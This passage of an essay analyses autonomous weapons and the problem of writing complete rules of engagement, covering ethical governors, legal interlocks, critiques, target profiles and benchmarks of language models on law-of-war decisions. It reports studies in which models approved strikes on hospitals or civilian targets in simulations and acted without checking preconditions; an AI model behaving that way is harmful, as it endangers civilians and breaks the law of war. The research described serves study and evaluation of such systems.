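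Before the mission, software translates the chart into an ontology. A reasoner then tries to prove that the assigned vehicles can carry out every goal, that at least one course of events might complete the mission, and that no course of events breaks a constraint.

These proofs depend on what people enter about each vehicle, including which constraints it "canIdentify" when a breach is near. Brutzman and colleagues left the signs of a coming breach out of the model, so somebody has to define them separately. If a planner enters that the example drone can identify a nearby hospital, the proof is therefore equally valid in clear air and in smoke.

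Another difficulty is that the ontology language allows for facts that nobody has stated, which is a serious flaw in a tool that should find gaps in a plan. Suppose that every mission must have a responsible commander and the planner forgets to name one. The reasoner infers that the mission has a commander whose name it doesn't know, instead of reporting the omission. Brutzman and colleagues had run into unwanted inferences of this kind and were exploring another language to avoid them.

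If the plan contains no constraint about surrender, it has no third exit that avoids the strike. The drone attacks the launcher, and the proof that it breaks no constraint in its plan is still correct.

### Rules of engagement as legal instruments

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal and technical system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. Most of the proposal concerns AI agents that make deals and payments for companies, but one part covers defence. An armed force would register each autonomous system and turn its ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan into legal instruments, which a legal officer would review. AULA would record which officer approved the plan.

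A component called the legal interlock checks each act against these instruments before the weapon performs it. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a central control system. A learned component may make the result stricter, but it can't turn a denial into permission. For chosen types of attack, the instruments can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

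The drafting method is the most original part of Blycha and colleagues' proposal. The drafter leaves a vague standard in ordinary language and attaches a precise rule, which doesn't have to mean the same thing. In their example, an agent has to act "as a good agent", and the attached rule makes it call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. They argue that this disposes of the objection that nobody can write "reasonable" in code, because such words can stay in ordinary language. The drafter can also appoint an evaluator (a person, a model or both) to compare each act with the vague standard and escalate doubtful ones.

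Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses don't constrain anything they omit. In their example, an online business's agent stays within its spending limit and deals only with approved customers, but misleads those customers about prices. They rely on escalation, legal review and later audits to catch such cases.

A drone without a radio link can't refer a decision to a human. AULA therefore puts the clauses on dedicated hardware inside the weapon, whose authority lapses outside the area, time and target types set in its mission plan. The surrendering crew are within all those limits, so the limits wouldn't prevent a strike on them. A drafter could adapt the rule about cinema tickets so that an unanswered question means no strike, but something on board would still have to detect that the question had arisen. An evaluator might do so. Blycha and colleagues would let it inform judgements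 of distinction and proportionality but leave those judgements to the commander and the legal officer, who have to make them before launch if the drone will be out of contact.

AULA also relies on layers of safeguards. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act gets past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one, which can be very small. Blycha and colleagues note that shared causes of failure weaken this protection, as the frost did for the hundred machines. A forgotten clause is one such cause, because if the commander's interlock and the legal officer's run the same incomplete rules, both will approve the strike.

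### What researchers have tested

The governor has a working prototype, demonstrated in simulation. The naval work has the longest practical history, drawing on sea trials with two uncrewed submarines, Phoenix and Aries, and on a simulator for rehearsing missions. But Brutzman and colleagues assumed that a robot could recognise a coming breach in time, and the 2022 paper gives no figures for how often one did.

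Kwik and colleagues did not build their system or make claims about how to implement it. They suggested testing the learned components statistically and the legal tests by formal and legal analysis. Blycha and colleagues are running AULA on a supercomputer to compare how much harm AI agents do under AULA and under existing controls, and will publish the results separately. Their main defence example is a fictional search-and-rescue flight in the mountains, and they have left lethal weapons to a later paper. The measured results they cite come from software that restrains language models giving advice for government departments, and the researchers who tested it excluded autonomous agents from their recommendations.

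The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. One went to a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Saab leads another team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

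Arkin is also working under the programme. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, explains how they would score a weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. A letter can show that the weapon does more than the law requires, for example by reducing harm to civilians even when this imposes extra burdens.

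The score depends on how difficult the mission is, what the weapon can do and how it behaves in many simulated variants of the mission. The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The paper describes the method but reports no scores.

Testing of this kind can reveal a failure whose cause nobody predicted, the same advantage that Tenenberg and Weber claimed for measured rates. But a simulator varies only the features its designers chose to vary. If the convoy never surrenders in any variant, a governor that ignores surrender can get a perfect score.

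### Freeze, act rashly or be hacked

The dilemma that Klincewicz drew from Dennett's robots is part of a longer argument against deploying autonomous weapons, with the ethical governor as its main target:

1. To obey the law of war and the ROE, a weapon has to work out which consequences of an attack matter.
2. If it examines every possible consequence it will never act, and if it skips some without knowing which ones matter it will act rashly.
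3. It therefore needs software that can pick out the relevant consequences, and that can correctly represent the scene in the first place.
4. Such software will be enormously complex.
5. Complex software has more bugs, which attackers can use to take control of the weapon.
6. Hijacked weapons would do more harm than the human misconduct that autonomous weapons could prevent.

Klincewicz concluded that states should never deploy these weapons, even if someone develops them. He added that the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive contains two conflicting requirements. Designers must minimise unintended attacks, which he thought requires complex software, and protect the weapon against tampering, which complexity makes harder.

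A fixed list of checks, like the one in the example rule, avoids the choice in the second premise. Klincewicz considered the similar objection that a governor needs only simple if-then rules and better computer vision. He replied with the convoy scenario, in which the drone "encounters", "discriminates" and "identifies" and the governor "assesses" and "determines". In his view, each verb hides an unsolved problem.

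That is a fair criticism of what the scenario assumes about perception, but it is less convincing about relevance. Once the drone has located a hospital, it can calculate from map coordinates whether the hospital lies within 200 metres, without searching through every possible consequence. But if the list of conditions is short, the weapon doesn't check anything missing from it. The rashness Klincewicz described is then the qualification problem again, except that it now falls to the people who wrote the rules instead of the weapon.

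The argument that complexity makes these weapons vulnerable to hijacking is also weaker than it looks. The governor is a separate module, so it can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly even if the classifier is huge. An attacker who gained control of the classifier could still feed the governor false information, such as that a bus is a launcher. Klincewicz's examples of military hacking include militants in Iraq who recorded the video from Predator drones, but access to a drone's video does not give an attacker control of its missiles.

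He conceded that a weapon with no communications would be difficult or impossible to hijack. But he thought it would suit only stable, predictable places, such as open desert or water, and that removing people entirely would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for deaths. The example drone is close to this case while its link is down, although it may still need satellite signals to find its position.

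Klincewicz admitted in a note that he had taken the sixth premise for granted and that it needed a more rigorous defence. Without one, hacking is a serious risk to weigh against the benefits, but not a reason never to deploy the weapons.

Freezing is also less harmful for a drone than for Dennett's robots, which were in a room with a live bomb. A designer can set a time limit for the governor's checks and make the drone hold fire if they are unfinished. The drone will then fail to strike some launchers, and people at the port may die as a result, but it won't attack before the checks are finished. The time limit doesn't help when a check is missing from the program altogether. When the constraints omit surrender, the governor finishes its checks quickly and permits the strike.

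### Three obstacles to following the law

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, started from the law instead of the software. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), he assumed that morally acceptable lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) must at least be able to follow the law of war. His second premise was that following the law takes abilities that people have without noticing, and that engineers have found hard to build. He concluded that the technical standard for such weapons is much higher than their supporters suppose, though engineers may one day meet it.

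One obstacle is that some legal rules permit actions, while others require or prohibit them. The rules also range from precise instructions, which resemble computer commands, to abstract principles that cover countless situations. The programs described above can handle some of this variety, since deontic logic was designed to represent permissions and obligations. Abstract principles are harder to encode because someone has to work out what they require in each case.

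Vague words are another obstacle. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How strict this rule is depends on the standard of reasonableness applied. Schieman compared the difficulty to telling his son not to hit people. He meant something like "unless they are physically harming you", but he struggled to state the exceptions exactly, and adding "unless it is strictly necessary" would have made the rule vague again.

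AULA's drafting method leaves "reasonable" in ordinary language, which is of limited help to a drone out of contact. Unless the drone carries an evaluator, it follows only the precise clause, and a court may decide afterwards whether its conduct was reasonable.

The last obstacle Schieman raises is that rules have to be read and weighed together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination. A program given only the text could not infer that reading.

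Schieman's most difficult case concerns vehicles. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 makes the red cross and red crescent the signs of protected medical staff and vehicles. In campaigns against insurgents, ROE have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care to the wounded. Schieman describes this as legally justifiable because the vehicles did not carry the sign. Yet the Convention exists to protect such care. However, insurgents had often used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight.

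The law is less favourable to the attacker than Schieman suggests. Lawyers generally hold that the emblem only signals protection that already exists, and a wounded fighter who can no longer fight is protected in any vehicle. This strengthens Schieman's point, because someone who reads only the rule about emblems will get the wrong answer.

A governor with the constraint "do not attack vehicles that carry the emblem" would permit an attack on an unmarked vehicle if an obligation called for it. Kwik and colleagues require a decision to pass every legal test, but a decision can pass separate tests without the program working out what one rule implies about another. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between priorities.

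A commander could resolve this conflict by forbidding attacks on any vehicle that seems to be collecting wounded people, and accepting that some weapons will escape. This rule could be written as an ordinary clause, although the drone would need to recognise what the people around the vehicle were doing. The obstacle is most serious when rules conflict in a way that nobody noticed before launch.

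### Better than soldiers, and compliance without understanding

The standard in Arkin's 2009 book, as Schieman explains, is that robots should follow the law better than human soldiers, who often break it. Arkin cited a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom approved of abusing or torturing civilians. A robot feels no fear or anger, can have better sensors, and can follow more cautious rules about collateral damage. Arkin never claimed that a robot would follow the law perfectly, and warned that some of the necessary abilities were unlikely to exist soon, including judging military necessity in the field and identifying targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

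Doing better than soldiers is a sensible standard, and under it an incomplete list of exceptions does not by itself rule out a weapon. But applying the standard requires measuring how often soldiers and robots attack wrongly in the same conditions, and the papers on the four designs contain no such comparison. An average error rate would also hide a difference in how the errors occur. Soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, as Schieman points out, and one may disobey while another does not. Every drone with the same missing clause will make the same mistake whenever that clause would have applied.

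Schieman takes another objection more seriously and has some sympathy for it. Commanders may need only a machine whose actions comply with the law, whether or not it understands or even represents the law. On this view, if a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct reliably spares civilians, there is little reason to demand more.

Schieman gives a philosophical answer and a practical one. The philosophical answer uses Paul Boghossian's account of rules, on which someone follows a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. As he types, Schieman notes, he complies with a possible rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it because it has no influence on him. By the same reasoning, a machine that happened to act lawfully would not be following the law.

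In practice, a machine trained on examples would learn, at best, something close to the law. It might learn to spare civilians in most circumstances, when the rule forbids targeting them in all circumstances. Because people can't easily see how a trained network reaches its outputs, they could not be confident that it had learned the right rule. Schieman also argues that such networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but struggle with unfamiliar ones.

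The philosophical answer establishes less than he needs. It shows that complying with a rule differs from following it, but a machine that spares civilians doesn't make them any safer by having accepted a rule. He also mentions the role of intention in criminal law, but that concerns the people who build and launch the weapon. The practical answer is stronger, because a test that contains only ordinary cases can't distinguish a machine that never targets civilians from one that hardly ever does.

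Because the governor's constraints are an explicit list, a legal officer can read them before launch and notice that the exception for surrender is missing. A trained network has no such list, but it may have learned to recognise surrender from examples even if nobody thought to write that exception down.

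## Whether learned models escape the two problems

A network can learn about surrender from examples, without a written clause. Engineers train a classifier on labelled pictures, or train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, by slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If soldiers in the text usually hold fire when someone raises their hands, the model becomes more likely to continue a new story that way. The same training covers leaking boats, missing oars and much else that McCarthy thought nobody could list.

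### Defaults that nobody wrote down

Regularities in a model's training data act as unstated default assumptions. Like the logicians' systems, the model reaches the usual conclusion unless something in its input counts against it. But a designer can read the defaults in Thielscher's system, and a single contrary fact is enough to remove one. In a trained model, a contrary fact is only one of many influences on the conclusion.

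A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows the difference. It asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although nobody can wash a car that is still at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated the mistake in seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated each model's preference for walking:

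s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. If a model treated the car's presence as a precondition, the score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need for the car lowered the whole curve, but in six of the models a short distance outweighed it, and they switched to driving only at a distance between 200 metres and three kilometres. The seventh answered correctly because its preference for walking was already weak. A weapon that worked this way might spare a surrendering crew when the launcher was hard to identify but fire on them when the launcher was unmistakable.

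Larger models do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues also gave ten models 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by a small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, adjusted its choices as well as the human raters did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden condition, but in 18% of trials it acted as if one still applied after the edit had removed it. In a weapon, that error would mean holding fire unnecessarily, which is much less serious than missing a condition. The ten models still missed about a quarter of the conditions that require something to be present, as in the car-wash example. Telling a model to list the necessary conditions first did not reliably help.

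Even a model that has the relevant knowledge may not use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that could not succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers added around the impossible part to prompt calculation. The best of 12 models rejected only 54.8% of them. Wu and colleagues kept the requests that made a model fail, so the result doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. But models that had accepted an impossible request could often supply the relevant fact when asked separately. A drone's software always has a task, which is to find and strike launchers, so a test that only asks it general questions about surrender could be misleading.

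### Learning preconditions and effects from observation

A program can also learn an explicit description of an action by comparing situations before and after it. Suppose a robot watches someone fill a kettle ten times. The kettle is under the tap with its lid open every time, and the kitchen window is shut six times. One cautious method treats every fact that held whenever the action worked as a precondition, so it keeps the tap and the lid and drops the window. If the window had been shut all ten times, the robot would have kept that condition too and refused to fill a kettle with the window open until it saw someone do so. This caution suits a weapon, because a program with too little experience learns too many conditions for acting rather than too few.

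The effects are the facts that changed between the two observations. If the robot records where the water is, it learns that carrying a full kettle also moves the water, without anyone supplying a state constraint. This helps with the ramification problem, but only for changes that have happened by the second observation. A program that compared Iraq just before and just after an air raid would learn that the lights went out, but not that people later fell ill.

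The method also needs someone to choose which facts to record. If nobody records whether the water main is on, the robot can't learn that filling depends on it, however many fillings it watches. The qualification problem then applies to the list of fluents instead of the list of preconditions.

Language models can fill some of this gap, because they have been trained on descriptions of far more actions than any robot could watch. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had them write preconditions and effects for 30 kinds of drone task, including deliveries and inspections, from short descriptions. With the best method, a standard planning program could solve 95.19% of the test problems. Huang and colleagues warned that such a plan might still be impossible under the true rules, so they also tested plans against descriptions they had checked. A forgotten precondition usually makes a problem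 easier to solve, so a model that left out the need for a charged battery could score higher than one that included it.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, tested the reverse arrangement, in which people supply the laws and models write the plans. Six models planned 100 cooking tasks, and a program checked each step against preconditions and effects for 77 actions and 262 objects. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure, which doesn't stop the plan but spoils the result. For example, a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Every step is possible, but the contamination is an indirect effect that the plan doesn't account for. When Lu and colleagues had models work out the state of the kitchen before each action, latent failures fell by up to 72%. Thielscher's procedure benefits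 similarly from keeping a list of the effects so far.

Knowing the preconditions doesn't guarantee that a model will check them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models tasks in which the instructions stated every requirement of every action. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the run, none solved more than 40%. Acting should have been no harder, since a model could have written the plan first and then carried it out. Most failed runs ended with a violated precondition, and the models seldom looked at the current state before changing it. A longer list of conditions would not have prevented these failures. A current model might do better, since at least one of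 the four tested was small and old.

### Tests on military decisions

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on the law of war. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and weapons, and asked each model to write a plan as the commander. Three military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to each plan and decided by majority vote whether it complied. The tests took place in January and February 2026, so newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

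| Model | Legal constraints it mentioned | Constraints its plans respected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38%, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians at 19%. The large commercial models erred mostly in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed. The three small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

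The two columns of figures rise and fall together, and Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that models break the law mainly because they fail to notice that a rule applies. If so, the large models, unlike the small ones, have learned most of the exceptions that a drafter might forget. In the five models that could reason explicitly before deciding, doing so raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

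The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models that used the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average. Judging errors could therefore explain the differences of a few points between the leading models, but they could hardly explain the 37-point gap between the weakest large model and the best small one.

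The models handled missing information badly. Li, Wang and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each plan from 0 to 1 as they deleted more of the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 with the full scenario to 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. The models did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the text no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they often just compared the numbers. This is the same mistake as assuming that no hospital is near because smoke hides it. Contradictory reports, which an enemy with decoys produces on purpose, lowered scores even more. With 40% of the facts contradicted, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48.

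An earlier study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), tested what models do over the course of a crisis. It ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all now superseded. In each run, one model controlled six invented nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target at least once in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. Estimated civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target averaged 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five.

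These results are worrying, but they aren't evidence of the qualification problem, because the menu labelled its targets plainly, with entries such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", and so involved no hidden exceptions. Drinkall acknowledged that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half of it consisted of strikes. No people played the same game for comparison.

Both tests also give the model different input than a weapon in the field would receive. When a written scenario mentions a hospital, the model doesn't have to find or recognise it. As in McCarthy's river puzzle, a reader can also assume that the author included whatever matters. A drone gets a camera image in which nobody has marked the important part. The scenarios contain no opponent who studies the model and adapts to it, and neither test measured how often human officers would have broken the same rules. A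 compliance score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that a drone running the same model would act lawfully in 92% of its strikes. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how many strikes raised a difficult legal question and how well the drone could see.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence on everyday knowledge. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To count as reliable on a family, a model had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

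Part of the drop is arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. That concentration raises the share of families passed, but drones with the same software would share the failures, and checking with another company's model might not prevent them. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

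About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often about position, direction or number. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Extra reasoning greatly improved answers in arithmetic and logic but made little difference to visual perception. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail that should have overturned its learned default, and it answered the familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle.

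The exam makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a smaller share than the best models did on a single try, and nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

Other vision tests give mixed results. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, compared with 96.1% for three human participants. In *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra was right on 85.6% of spatial questions that depended on a distance threshold, compared with 71.3% for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. A current model might therefore be better than a soldier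 at judging whether a building is within 200 metres of a launcher, but miscount the people standing nearby.

### How far broad knowledge goes

An optimist can argue that the broad knowledge in learned models now supplies most of the exceptions that drafters leave out. Large models' scores on legal constraints support this, as does the match between the best model and human raters on hidden conditions. Given a verbal description of the surrendering crew, a leading model would very probably recommend against the strike. It could also list almost any ordinary obstacle to rowing that McCarthy's dunce might raise.

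A sceptic can reply that the gap is now in perception, consistency and the handling of unusual inputs. The exam supports this too, along with Schieman's practical doubt about compliance without understanding, that a machine might learn only something close to the rule. For a weapon, the sceptic has the stronger case, because the surrendering crew appears as a small patch in a drone's camera image, possibly behind smoke, and the drone has to be right on every sortie.

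Broad training also can't give a model information about recent local events. It could teach the model that armies capture launchers and that ceasefires begin, but not that the drone's own army had just captured this launcher. With that general knowledge, the drone could at least request an update if it had a working radio.

### Models small enough to carry

The strongest models run in data centres, which a jammed drone can't reach, so it has to use a model that fits on board. To simulate this, Li, Wang and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop whose graphics processor had 16 gigabytes of memory and drew about 150 watts. The models took around half a minute per decision and almost never met a five-second limit.

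Engineers can make a model smaller and faster by storing its numbers less precisely. Cutting them from 16 bits to 4 reduced the average time to between 17 and 20 seconds, but fewer than 15% of decisions met the limit. Compliance also fell sharply, from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the best of the three models reached only 14.5%. A model that seemed to comply with the law in the laboratory could therefore comply much less often once compressed to fit the drone, so engineers would have to repeat the legal tests on the compressed version.

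Two of these small models date from 2024, and current models of the same size may be considerably better. But newer small models still do worse than large ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, answered 68.7% of questions correctly on a single try but was reliable on only 18.6% of the families.

The classifier in the example drone is a different kind of network from a language model. It only sorts vehicles into types, so it needs much less computing power and can run quickly on board. It may be very accurate, but it has learned nothing about surrender, refugees or bridges. Evidence that a leading language model understands these things doesn't apply to it.

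A commander can still use a large model before launch, when the radio works and there is time to think. The model would probably point out that the example rule doesn't mention surrender or passing civilians, and it could draft the missing clauses for a legal officer to check. The drone would then need software to recognise raised hands in its camera image, and it couldn't consult the large model if something happened after takeoff that the added clauses didn't cover.

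## Limits on place, time and target as a substitute for complete rules

A commander who can't write a rule for every situation can choose a mission in which fewer situations arise. A drone that searches for launchers for two hours over a populated valley may encounter refugees, ambulances and allied patrols. If the same drone spends ten minutes over an island with only an enemy missile base, it will probably encounter none of them, so the same short rule comes much closer to covering every case. The island resembles a closed domain like chess more than the valley does, although it isn't fully closed.

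The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar argument on legal grounds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC argues that because users can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, they must make sure in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

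### What each limit does

Limiting a weapon to a smaller area makes each strike safer only if that area has fewer refugees for each launcher, or if analysts know it better. If launchers and refugees are spread evenly, halving the area halves both the wrong strikes and the correct ones. A smaller area is easier to know because analysts can look at every building in two square kilometres before launch, but not in two hundred.

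A time limit helps because information goes out of date. Suppose that someone checks the area just before launch and finds no civilians, and that groups of civilians enter it at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that at least one group has entered within t hours is:

P(civilians have entered) = 1 − e^(−t/20)

That is 9.5% after two hours but only 1.2% after 15 minutes. A short mission also leaves less time for a ceasefire to begin or for friendly troops to capture a launcher.

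Limits on the type of target work best for objects whose military role is stable. Lawyers call weapons, tanks, military radars and warships "military objectives by nature". A hotel or a truck becomes a target only through its use, its location or the enemy's plans for it, and can stop being one at any time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Launchers have no civilian use, so the example rule already meets this limit. However, a launcher that friendly troops have captured still looks like a target.

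A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a fault that would affect every strike, though it doesn't make any one strike more likely to be right. A drone with one missile can destroy only one vehicle by mistake. A cap also limits the combined effects of strikes. If four bridges lead to a hospital, a single strike can block only one of them. States have used a similar cap in the treaty that bans cluster munitions, which exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target.

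### Defending a ship against missiles

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, typically a fast-firing gun with its own radar that shoots at missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. The crew can switch it to an automatic mode when they expect an attack, because a person may be too slow to aim at a missile travelling at 300 metres a second.

This is a favourable case because place, time and target are all limited. The gun has a short range, an engagement lasts seconds, and few civilian objects fly fast and low straight at a warship. The type of target also removes the need to list most of the exceptions to the example rule, because a missile in flight has no crew who might surrender, carries no passengers and can't change hands. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in similar settings, where the targets are usually missiles, radars and warships,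 civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and an operator can nearly always intervene.

Even here, a short list isn't quite complete. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, reflective strips that confuse radar. The automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 were also defending against missiles, but in airspace that friendly aircraft were using.

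### Target profiles

The *Jarrett*'s gun responded to a radar signal, and chaff can produce a signal much like a missile's. Richard Moyes addressed this kind of gap between a signal and its source in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. He distinguished applying force to a "where and when", as gunners do when they aim a shell at a place, from applying force to a "what". A weapon that applies force to a "what" needs a target profile, the set of conditions, including sensor readings, under which it will strike.

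Many anti-personnel mines detonate when a weight of more than 10 kilograms presses on the pressure plate. They are meant for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set them off. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which excludes most people but not a farmer's tractor.

Let P be the set of things that fit the profile and T the set of things the commander intends to attack. Then P ∖ T, the things in P but not in T, contains everything the weapon would strike by mistake, and T ∖ P contains the targets it would miss. A designer can make the profile narrower to reduce P ∖ T, but the weapon will then usually miss more targets. The commander can also choose the setting. If C is the set of things that will be in the area while the weapon is active, it will not strike the wrong kind of thing as long as:

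(P ∖ T) ∩ C = ∅

Limits on place, time and target can substitute for complete rules when nothing present fits the weapon's target profile by accident. A fence around a minefield works this way, because it keeps children and goats out without changing the mines. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that attacks the kind of ordinary truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in similar trucks, so that profile would be dangerous almost anywhere people live.

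Commanders can apply this test only if they know what P contains. A goat's weight is easy to check, but nobody can list all the images that would score above 90% on the example drone's classifier. Article 36 proposed banning systems that apply force under conditions people can't effectively understand, and systems that could change those conditions themselves. Whether the first ban would cover the drone depends on how much understanding counts as effective.

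A perfect profile would still not protect the surrendering crew, because their launcher belongs to both P and T.

### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Limits on a mission rest on assumptions about the setting, such as the absence of civilians in the valley, and those assumptions can turn out to be false after launch. A designer can have the drone test some of them in flight and return to base if one proves false. The drone can compare its satellite position with an estimate from its own motion sensors, which would reveal crude interference with the satellite signal. It can measure how much of the 200-metre circle its camera can see and treat smoke as a reason to stop. It can also compare the number of launchers it finds with the number intelligence officers expected. If they expected four and the classifier has found thirty, the commander approved the mission on a false assumption,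 because either the officers were wrong or the enemy has parked dummies.

The drone can monitor only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, so the list of tests may be incomplete too. General tests help because they can catch changes that nobody listed. For example, the software could compare the ground with a picture from an hour earlier and stop the mission if the two differ too much. That test might detect a column of refugees, a burning building or a new roadblock. But long shadows and fresh snow might also trigger it, so the drone would sometimes turn back unnecessarily.

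The assumption that the classifier is accurate can also fail. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that automatic target recognition now works at about a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. But the models need constant new data as the enemy gets better at evading them. A commander could therefore set an expiry date for each version of the classifier, after which no drone may fire based on its results.

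### When the link is lost

A drone can easily detect one broken assumption, the loss of its communications link. It can then fly home, circle until the link returns, disarm itself or carry on under narrower rules. In 1907, states agreed that unanchored naval mines must become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. The ICRC wants a similar rule for any autonomous weapon that its users can't monitor and switch off. Such a weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The Pentagon's directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after they lose contact.

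The example rule instead makes a lost link one of its conditions for firing. An enemy who jams the drone therefore helps satisfy the rule and also prevents the commander from calling off the strike. But if the drone always returned to base when it lost contact, the enemy could stop it just by jamming, which is a strong military reason to let it continue.

Holding fire isn't always the safe choice either. If a ship's gun holds fire because its software is unsure, a missile may hit the ship. Let p be the probability that an approaching object is a missile, and suppose that the missile would kill 50 sailors unless the gun stopped it. If the only other possibility is a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, firing saves lives on average when:

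p × 50 > (1 − p) × 2

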